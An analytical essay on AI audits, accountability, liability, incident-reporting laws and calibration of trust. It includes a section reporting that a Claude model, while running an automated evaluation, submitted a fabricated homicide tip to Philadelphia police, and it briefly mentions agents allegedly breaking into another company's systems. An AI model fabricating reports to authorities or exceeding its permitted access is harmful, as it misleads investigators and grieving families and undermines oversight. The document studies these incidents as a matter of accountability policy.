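The best evidence about who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report the results to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. They left 240 under the existing rules and randomly chose the other 233 for a new system with four parts:

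- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900, which was enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

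Under the existing rules, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. This was less than the measurements should have cost, and some auditors had apparently not taken them. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings.

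Across all pollutants, 56% of readings at these plants were within the limit on the repeat visits, but auditors had reported about 85%. If auditors never reported a reading within the limit as over it, about a third of the readings they passed were actually over the limit. Under the new system, the same calculation gives about one in 12, so an auditor's "pass" had become much more informative, though some false reporting continued.

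Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. This suggests the new system didn't work only by attracting more honest people. Gujarat already had rules to protect auditors' independence before the experiment. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. These safeguards hadn't stopped plants from seeking out auditors who would give them a favourable report.

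Average pollution also fell under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This pattern fits the regulator's penalties, which were harshest for plants far above the limit. Better audits reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

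The experiment tested the new system as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part helped, but the researchers had not randomised it separately. Paying auditors from a central fund might have done little if plants had still chosen them. The money in the fund was raised for the study, so the experiment doesn't show that an industry would agree to pay into one.

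Duflo and colleagues warn that the result may not hold even for pollution rules in other countries, so applying it to AI requires more caution. Smoke has a legal limit, and a second team can measure it with the same equipment, but many questions about AI, such as whether a model would help someone build a weapon, have no agreed unit of measurement. The conflict of interest probably does carry over, since an AI auditor who depends on the developer for future work has the same reason to please the client.

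### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, an employer can't use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

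The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it recommends 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women for interview, women's selection rate is 0.7 of men's. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, though other discrimination laws still apply. The audit also doesn't have to establish whether the tool picks good candidates, and a tool that chose people at random from a large pool would have ratios close to 1.

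Five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports (about 5% of employers) and 13 notices (about 3%).

The study can't show that about 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it. Under the city's narrow definition, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use identical software and have different duties. If one gives the score 60% of the weight, it needs an audit. If the other gives the score 40% and the interview 60%, it doesn't, as long as the score can't overrule the interview. Each employer decides for itself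 whether its use of a tool meets the definition, and a job seeker can't see how it decided.

A missing report could therefore mean that an employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or has done the audit and kept it private. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which investigators can count the employers who comply but not those who break the law. The law's effect on discrimination is equally hard to measure, because nobody knows how many tools employers use.

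The same discretion makes the published audits an unreliable guide to the rest. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, other research suggests that many hiring tools fall short of this threshold, so the researchers reasoned that employers were more likely to publish good results than bad ones. For example, if 60 of 100 audits had good results, and employers published 15 of those 60 but only one of the other 40, the success rate among published audits would be 94%, while the true rate would be 60%.

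Employers have a financial reason to behave this way. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit that shows bias could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. Enforcement also depended on complaints from people who mostly couldn't know they had grounds to complain. The researchers knew of no complaints to the department when they published.

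New York's law places its duties on employers, but most employers rent their hiring tools from vendors. The auditor an employer hires therefore usually has no direct access to the vendor's training data or the model's workings. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear. Outside New York too, people who work on AI audits haven't agreed on what makes an auditor independent, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute.

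In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law. It called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and its inaccurate reviews of compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential breaches among 32 companies, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These breaches are only potential because employers still partly decide whether the law covers a tool. But the gap suggests that the department was also missing problems that a more careful reviewer could find. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's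 recommendations.

An audit law for other kinds of AI could avoid some of these problems. The city could have required every employer that uses hiring software to register it and state whether the law applied. It could also have collected the audit reports itself instead of leaving employers to post them. The department could then have used missing reports to decide which employers to investigate.

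### Levels of assurance for the most capable models

Audits of the most capable models are still mostly voluntary, and some may involve far more work than others. Brundage, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much an auditor saw. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

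| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Parts of the internals of key systems, samples of training and testing logs, safety cases, incident records and interviews with staff | That the samples are typical and nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditor |
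| 3. High | Several years | All models in full, training data, records of computing use, and major decisions as staff make them | That the monitoring equipment works and nobody has tampered with the hardware |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, though a more skilful tester might get a different result. At level 2, the auditor could repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure. Neither level would reliably expose a company that was hiding a model. At level 3, an auditor could compare the company's total computing use with the training it had declared to detect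 a large secret project.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026, but thought level 3 would be very difficult and level 4 infeasible without more research. They roughly estimate that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year.

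A shortage of qualified people may be a bigger obstacle than money. The paper estimates that the organisations specialising in frontier AI safety assessments have only a few hundred full-time staff between them. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. The proposal would bar a lead auditor from directly holding shares in the company under audit, but other team members could hold them if they disclosed them. That is a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce, although a specialist with shares could still do the most important part of the audit.

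The proposal is weaker on payment. Its rules would forbid fees that depend on the result and require auditors to avoid relying heavily on a single client. But Brundage and colleagues admit that an auditor might still be lenient with a company to win more work from it. The money would have to come from someone other than the audited company only at level 3. They suggest sources including insurers, funds run by regulators and a levy on the industry, but don't choose between them because there is little evidence about which works.

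Insurers have an interest in accurate audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer pays only up to the limit of its policy, so it has less reason to care about damage beyond that. A fund run by a regulator is closer to what worked in Gujarat. The regulator could also assign auditors at random, although this is difficult when only two or three organisations can do a particular test.

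Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason to want someone else to judge how much auditing is worth paying for. The levels are still just as useful, and the paper lists what each one would miss.

### Illinois requires an audit from 2028

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law is otherwise similar to those of California and New York, which rely more on published plans and incident reports. The bill, SB 315, passed the state House 110–0 and the state Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and became law in July 2026.

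The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. From January 2028, they must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with this part of the law.

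The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must show the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the Act. The company can require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and take no notes away.

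The Act mainly gives auditors access to records. It doesn't mention access to a model's internals, tests of the model or interviews with staff, although an auditor could argue that some of these are necessary. How much an audit checks depends largely on how auditors understand their task. A company writes its own framework and sets its own risk thresholds, so an auditor could confirm that it followed a weak plan and stop there. But the same part of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking for compliance has good reason to test a company's claim that its safeguards stop people from using a model to make weapons.

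The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also explain the audit's methods and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

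The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact their copy too. The Act anticipates that officials may hold an unredacted copy, since it exempts such copies from public records requests, but it gives them no explicit right to one. The company therefore controls how much of the auditor's required report anyone else can read.

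The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat under the old rules. The Illinois Act has some protections that may help, such as a public report with a named signatory whose reputation would suffer if the company later had a serious accident. But it doesn't require a second team to repeat any of the auditor's work, so a lenient audit might go unnoticed for years.

Other governments are considering more control over auditors. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the US government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large frontier developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Licensing could set a minimum level of competence, but it would do less to reduce the conflict of interest if developers could still choose the licensed auditor they found easiest to deal with.

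### Comfort and knowledge

Stricter rules for auditors don't address a more basic criticism by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power argued that because audits reward whatever an auditor can check, organisations produce procedures, forms and records, and auditors examine these systems of control instead of the work itself. An audit may then reassure people without giving them much knowledge. Failed audits rarely discredit the practice, because people usually respond by demanding more auditing.

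Brundage and colleagues warn that it is easy to audit "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". New York's law, for example, requires a ratio that an auditor can calculate from a spreadsheet, and a hiring tool can score well on it while choosing candidates badly. In Illinois, an auditor will have to assess a company's internal controls but might never test a model.

The evidence from Gujarat supports only part of Power's criticism. Under the old rules, plants submitted reports in a standard format from certified auditors, and many of the numbers were false. The engineering colleges then measured the smoke and waste water again, which revealed what the reports had not. Plants under the new system polluted less. Power's criticism is therefore stronger against audits that only check records than against audits that test the outcome people care about.

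In such an audit of a sepsis alarm, a second team could take a random sample of patients, decide from their medical records who had sepsis and when, and compare the results with the first auditor's figures. For a language model, the team could repeat a sample of the developer's safety tests without notice, or try to get past safeguards that the first auditor had approved.

Random rechecks work best when there are many audits. If a regulator rechecks 20% of plants, an auditor who falsifies readings at ten of them has an 89% chance of facing at least one recheck (1 − 0.8^10). At the same rate, an auditor who files one false report on an AI company has only a 20% chance. With so few frontier developers, a regulator would have to recheck nearly every audit to have the same effect.

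Catastrophic risks are harder still to audit, because auditors can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether safeguards work. They can count how often safeguards stop a simulated attack, but real attackers may try something else, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Auditors can at least check the company's records to see whether it ran the tests it described and acted on the results.

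## Accountability when trust fails

An auditor can report that a company skipped its own safety tests, but the report doesn't make the company do anything. To hold the company accountable, an institution has to ask why it skipped the tests, decide whether the answer is good enough, and act if it isn't.

### Explaining, judging and facing consequences

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085, William I ordered the landholders of England to give a count of what they owned, which his agents listed in the Domesday Books. Citizens now expect the authorities to account to them instead. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, tells this history to explain how the word came to cover almost any virtue in government. He compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposes a narrower definition that can be used to check whether a particular official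 or organisation is accountable.

This definition treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, with three steps. Suppose a patient dies of sepsis and the ward's alarm never went off. First, the vendor (the actor) has to tell a regulator (the forum) how the alarm scored the patient and justify how it tested the alarm. The regulator can then ask questions, such as why the vendor released the last update without testing it on elderly patients. Finally, the regulator judges the vendor's conduct, and the vendor may have to pay a fine or withdraw the alarm.

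The definition covers more than formal legal processes. A forum can be a court or a parliament, but also a manager or a journalist. The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman usually can't enforce a recommendation, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from volunteering information.

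Bovens writes "consequences" instead of "sanctions" because "sanctions" suggests formal punishment, and a forum can also reward good conduct. Lindberg replies that "sanction" never meant only punishment in English. He also complains that the language of actors and forums gives old ideas new names and blurs the difference between accountability and other limits on power. I think the complaint about blurring is overstated. A rival that undercuts a vendor's prices limits what the vendor can do, but it can't demand an explanation, so Bovens's definition doesn't count this as accountability.

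The definition also excludes transparency and consultation, which AI documents often treat as part of accountability. When a vendor publishes its error rates, a forum can use them, but nobody in particular has to read them or respond. Consultation, such as asking patients what they want before buying an alarm, may be wise, but accountability mainly concerns what people have already done.

### The 2019 guidelines put to the test

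Accountability is the last of the seven requirements in the European expert group's guidelines, which divide it into auditability, reducing and reporting negative impacts, documenting trade-offs, and redress. The table compares these parts with Bovens's elements and adds an invented example for the sepsis alarm.

| Bovens's element | In the 2019 guidelines | For the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A relationship between an actor and a forum | Developers, deployers and auditors all appear, but not who answers to whom | The vendor answers to the hospital's patient safety committee |
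| An obligation | None in law; organisations choose whether to follow the guidelines | The purchase contract requires it |
| Explaining and justifying conduct | Organisations should be able to report what led to an outcome | The vendor explains any missed case that ends in death |
| Questions from the forum | Auditors should be able to assess algorithms, data and design | The committee can see test results and question engineers |
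| Judgement | Auditors evaluate the system, with no standard for passing | The committee decides whether the vendor took proper care |
| Possible consequences | "Adequate redress" for unjust harm, from nobody in particular | The hospital switches off the alarm and withholds payment |

The guidelines are strongest on explanation and weakest on the forum and the consequences. A company could satisfy most of the requirement by keeping excellent records of its alarm's decisions, yet never have to show those records to anyone with the power to act on them.

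The group had no power to set up a court or fine anyone, and it couldn't name the right regulator for every kind of AI in one document. It did suggest that organisations appoint a person in charge of ethics or set up an ethics board. Such a board could count as a forum, because Bovens allows an actor to answer to a superior in the same organisation. But the organisation would choose the board's members and could ignore them. The group could have added one sentence asking each organisation to state publicly which outside body it answers to and what that body can do.

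Translation adds to the vagueness. Bovens points out that French, German, Dutch and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and don't clearly separate it from "responsibility". A manager who reads the requirement in one of these languages could reasonably conclude that taking their responsibilities seriously is enough.

### Who takes the blame for a trusted machine

Some critics think that calling AI trustworthy makes it harder to hold the right party accountable. Ryan, who holds that machines can only be relied on, not trusted, argues that talk of trustworthy AI makes people think of software as a person and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it. If a vendor says "you can trust our alarm" and the alarm fails, it sounds as though the alarm broke the trust. But an alarm can't justify its conduct to a regulator, and a fine would have no effect on it.

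In a 2018 essay, *No One Should Trust AI*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that trust is a relationship between peers, and that people shouldn't need to trust AI because engineers can build it for accountability. Engineers can keep records of how they built and tested a system, and of what it did, so that others can find the people responsible after an accident. Bryson has also opposed giving AI systems legal personality, partly because companies could use them to shield themselves from liability.

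In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and the airline refused to pay. When he took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

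The case shows that the temptation Ryan describes is real, but it also supports the other side, because the customer's trust in the chatbot didn't weaken his claim against the airline. If anything, it helped him, since the tribunal found that he had reasonably relied on what the chatbot told him. People also trust elevators, in the ordinary sense of the word, and can still sue a company that failed to maintain one. Defenders of trustworthy AI, such as Zanotti and colleagues, can therefore accept every duty Ryan wants to place on developers.

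This reply works wherever another rule already determines who is accountable, as consumer law did for the airline. It is weaker for a voluntary guideline that attaches its requirements to "AI systems", because readers have only the guideline's wording from which to work out who must meet them. Neither Ryan nor Bryson measured whether the word "trustworthy" changes whom people blame, so we can still only guess how much harm it does.

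### Planning for overseers who fail

Naming a responsible person isn't enough if that person does the job badly. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites research suggesting that people are not reliable overseers. They may lack the competence to spot an error, or have a reason to let it pass, such as a doctor's need to get through forty alerts in a morning.

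Laux distinguishes oversight that is part of a decision from oversight that corrects it. Nolla Health's acne pilot in Utah uses both. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews those for the next 400 afterwards. A doctor who approves prescriptions carelessly lets mistakes through. By the time of a later review, any mistake has already reached the patient, so the review's usefulness depends on how fast the doctor finds it.

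Laux's remedy comes from democratic theory. Constitutions limit terms of office, divide powers and let courts overturn decisions because any office-holder may turn out to be incompetent or corrupt. This institutionalised distrust gives citizens better grounds for trusting the government, since they don't have to rely on one person's character. He derives six principles from it for overseeing AI, which include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their terms, having them decide collectively and letting courts review what they do.

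In our hospital, the manager who can switch off the alarm might hold that role for two years, give written reasons for leaving it on after a bad month, and need a colleague's agreement. A patient's family could challenge the decision.

Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a hospital reviewer misses 20 of every 100 bad decisions. A second reviewer who also misses 20%, independently of the first, would leave only four undetected. But if both trained on the same examples and read the same summary screen, they may miss the same 20, and the hospital would be paying for a second review that catches nothing new.

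Overseers also need oversight, but adding another layer on top only moves the problem up. Democracies partly avoid this by having institutions check each other, so that a court can overrule a minister and parliament can change the law that the court applies. AI oversight could work similarly, with auditors reviewing companies, regulators rechecking auditors' work, and courts hearing complaints about regulators. This matters most in public services because, as Laux and colleagues note, citizens often have no choice about using and paying for them, so they can't go elsewhere if a system is bad.

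### When accounting gets in the way of the work

O'Neill gave the opposite warning in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. British hospitals, schools, universities and police forces had to meet more and more targets and record more and more of what they did, and she argued that this distorted the work it was supposed to improve. Hospitals had to concentrate on waiting times even where other things mattered more to patients, and schools had reason to promote subjects in which top grades were easier to get. Professionals had less time for the people they served and answered mostly to regulators and funders, although they were supposed to be accountable to the public.

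The sepsis alarm could easily produce this result. With Epic's newer model, catching one case means dealing with 21 to 35 alerts. If a nurse had to spend three minutes explaining the response to each alert, the forms would take between one and almost two hours for every case caught. This would leave less time for patients, including some with sepsis that the alarm missed. And if managers ask nurses to justify their response only when they ignore an alert, nurses will learn to follow every alert. The record would then look excellent, even though nurses were no longer using their judgement to correct the alarm.

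O'Neill calls for "intelligent accountability", in which institutions have some room to govern themselves and explain their work to people with the time and experience to assess it. Her lecture relies on examples and doesn't measure how much damage targets did. Some professions have also used appeals to their own judgement to hide bad practice. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat is a counterexample, because stricter checks led auditors to report more honestly and reduced pollution.

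Still, the new checks in Gujarat worked by remeasuring a sample of the smoke, not by having factories fill in more forms. This approach is compatible with both Laux's and O'Neill's arguments. A hospital could similarly have two experienced doctors study twenty missed cases a year in depth, with the power to demand changes, and stop requiring a form for every alert. The hospital would still distrust its staff enough to check their work, but the checks would not take up most of their time.

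### Suing over a defective system

Courts have the strongest powers of any forum, but a patient harmed by AI may struggle to prove a case. The vendor has the test results and logs, and even its own engineers may not know why the system produced a particular score.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, it would also have let courts presume, in some conditions, that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

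Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, as under its 1985 predecessor, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if nobody was at fault. The new directive settles an old uncertainty by treating software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduces through an update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones.

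Suppose a patient's family sues the vendor of a sepsis alarm sold in 2027. They have to prove that the alarm was defective, that the patient suffered harm and that the defect caused it. The directive helps them in several ways:

- If they present enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the vendor doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the alarm was defective. It does the same if the alarm broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
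- If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family may only have to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely.

The vendor can rebut each presumption. It can also generally avoid liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may limit this defence.

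The hardest part for the family would be showing that the alarm was defective. An alarm set to catch 60% of cases misses four in ten when it is working normally. The legal test is whether the alarm provides the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the vendor stated the 60% figure clearly, one missed case would be weak evidence of a defect. The family would have a stronger claim if they could show that a recent update had lowered the figure to 40%. A breach of the AI Act's safety requirements could also help them, but those requirements won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, the family would have to rely mainly on device law.

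The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. Someone who loses a job because of a biased hiring tool has to rely on discrimination law or national rules on fault. The withdrawn proposal might have helped them with the evidence.

### Reporting incidents

Someone has to know they have been harmed before they can sue. Incident reporting requires the company to tell an authority what went wrong, whether or not anyone has complained.

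| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Set by each member state | In practice from December 2027, with the first high-risk rules |
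| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay" | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Since January 2026 |
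| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |

The table mostly doesn't apply to the sepsis alarm, because the AI Act leaves deaths involving medical devices to the medical devices regulation, which already requires manufacturers to report them within 10 days. That only works if somebody connects the death with the alarm. When the alarm doesn't sound and a patient dies of sepsis, the staff attribute the death to the illness.

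California defines a critical safety incident narrowly, so many failures would not count as one. The definition covers death or injury from a loss of control over a frontier model, or from someone stealing or tampering with the model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases such a risk.

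### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was carrying out an automated test that involved inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which described the murder and had a form for tips. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of a suspect. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

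**Explanation.** Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic's account gives 8 October, which may refer to a meeting the two sides held the day after the first notice. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this and other cases, some involving websites run by US government agencies. It also briefed the White House and notified each agency.

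Anthropic said the model seemed to be producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The model's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. The headline of PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police reveals how digital agents* (2026) makes the same point, that agents can follow instructions and still cause trouble. The blame-shifting argument is useful in practice here. Claude did send a false tip, but Anthropic needs to justify its own conduct, because its people wrote the instructions and let the model act on live websites.

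The police had a chance to question Anthropic when they met its representatives. They publicly called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting Claude's false tip "unacceptable" and said that the company had to strengthen its safeguards. They found no sign that their systems had been breached, but did not think this made a fabricated account of a homicide any less serious. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), they reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

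**Consequences.** Anthropic suffered bad publicity, which counts as a consequence under Bovens's definition. It also made substantial changes, though by its own choice. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, built tools that blocked the described cases in its own tests, and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

The case therefore has a clear actor, a forum that asked questions and passed judgement, and some consequences, but the obligation is doubtful. A false tip that nobody acted on appears to fit none of California's categories, and New York's law had not taken effect. In September, Anthropic's chief executive and other technology leaders had signed what President Trump called a "constitution" for policing themselves, which he described as "morally binding". Bovens would accept a moral obligation, but a company that polices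 itself is its own forum. Around the same time, OpenAI's agents allegedly broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. ABC News reports that this incident led to a lawsuit, and a court, by contrast, is a forum that OpenAI can't decline to answer.

Stricter deadlines would have made little difference in Philadelphia. Of the 81 days between the tip and the date police say they learned of it, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about it. The remaining nine days would have met California's 15-day limit but missed New York's 72-hour limit, if either had applied. But these limits run from when a company learns of an incident or establishes that one has occurred, so a company that monitors its models badly can still comply with them. A law aimed at the longer delay would have to require companies to review, within days, what their agents do on other people's websites.

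Anthropic says that live internet access will stay off until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". As things stand, Anthropic will decide for itself when its monitoring is good enough. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a lab that works on AI oversight, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for third-party verification.

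## Whether people's trust matches what systems deserve

Audits, track records and penalties can make a system more deserving of trust without changing how much anyone trusts it. Nurses might ignore a thoroughly tested hospital alarm, or they might stop examining patients it hasn't flagged. Psychologists and engineers studied this mismatch in pilots, ships' crews and factory operators long before hospitals bought AI.

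### Calibration

The standard account comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust automation too much tend to misuse it by relying on it where it fails, while those who trust it too little tend to reject useful help, which is called disuse. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

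A person's trust in a system can be right on average but wrong in particular settings. Suppose the sepsis alarm catches 80% of cases on surgical wards and 40% on maternity wards, with equally many cases on each kind of ward. A doctor who believes it catches 60% everywhere is right about the overall rate but underestimates the alarm on surgical wards and overestimates it on maternity wards. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in what a system can do produce only small differences in trust. They also ask how specific trust is to a particular function or moment. A nurse with very specific trust would trust Epic's alarm less during a patient's first hour, before the blood count arrives, than afterwards.

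Making everyone more sceptical would not fix calibration, because trusting people aren't always gullible. In one experiment in the review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the rest noticed 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using, but present this as an idea for further research.

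### NIST's formula for trust

To check calibration, someone has to measure both how much people trust a system and how much trust it deserves. In 2021, NIST published a draft that tried to put the first of these into an equation. Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, multiply two quantities, each between 0 and 1:

trust = user trust potential × perceived system trustworthiness

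User trust potential is a person's general readiness to trust AI, which may depend on personality, culture, age and experience. Perceived trustworthiness is in turn the product of how usable the system is and how good its technical characteristics look to the user. The draft lists nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. The user's view of them is a weighted sum:

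perceived technical trustworthiness = sum of (*p* × *s*) over the nine characteristics

Here *p* is a characteristic's relevance to the task as a share of the total relevance of all nine characteristics. The sufficiency of the system's score, *s*, is the measured score divided by the risk of the task, which the user rates from 1 to 10.

The draft compares a doctor using a diagnostic system in critical care with a student using a music recommender. Both systems are 90% accurate. The doctor rates the relevance of accuracy at 9 out of 10, and the doctor's nine relevance ratings add up to 65, so accuracy has a weight of 9/65, or 0.138. (Stanton and Jensen print 0.1238 by mistake.) The doctor rates the risk at 10, so the sufficiency is 0.9/10 = 0.09, and accuracy contributes 0.138 × 0.09, or about 0.012, to the doctor's trust. The student also rates accuracy at 9, but the student's ratings add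 up to 44 and the risk is 2, so accuracy contributes 0.205 × 0.45 = 0.092, more than seven times as much.

The formula reflects the sensible idea that the same accuracy can be good enough for songs and not for diagnoses, but dividing by risk gives odd results. In critical care, the formula divides every score by 10, so a diagnostic system that scored 100% on all nine characteristics would reach only 0.1. The draft's music recommender scores 5% on safety and zero on privacy and accountability, yet its nine contributions add up to about 0.29. The diagnostic system does far better on most of the list but gets about 0.07. Adding the scores also lets strengths offset a disqualifying weakness. The doctor rates accountability 10 out of 10 for relevance and the system scores zero on it, but this removes less than a sixth of the available total.

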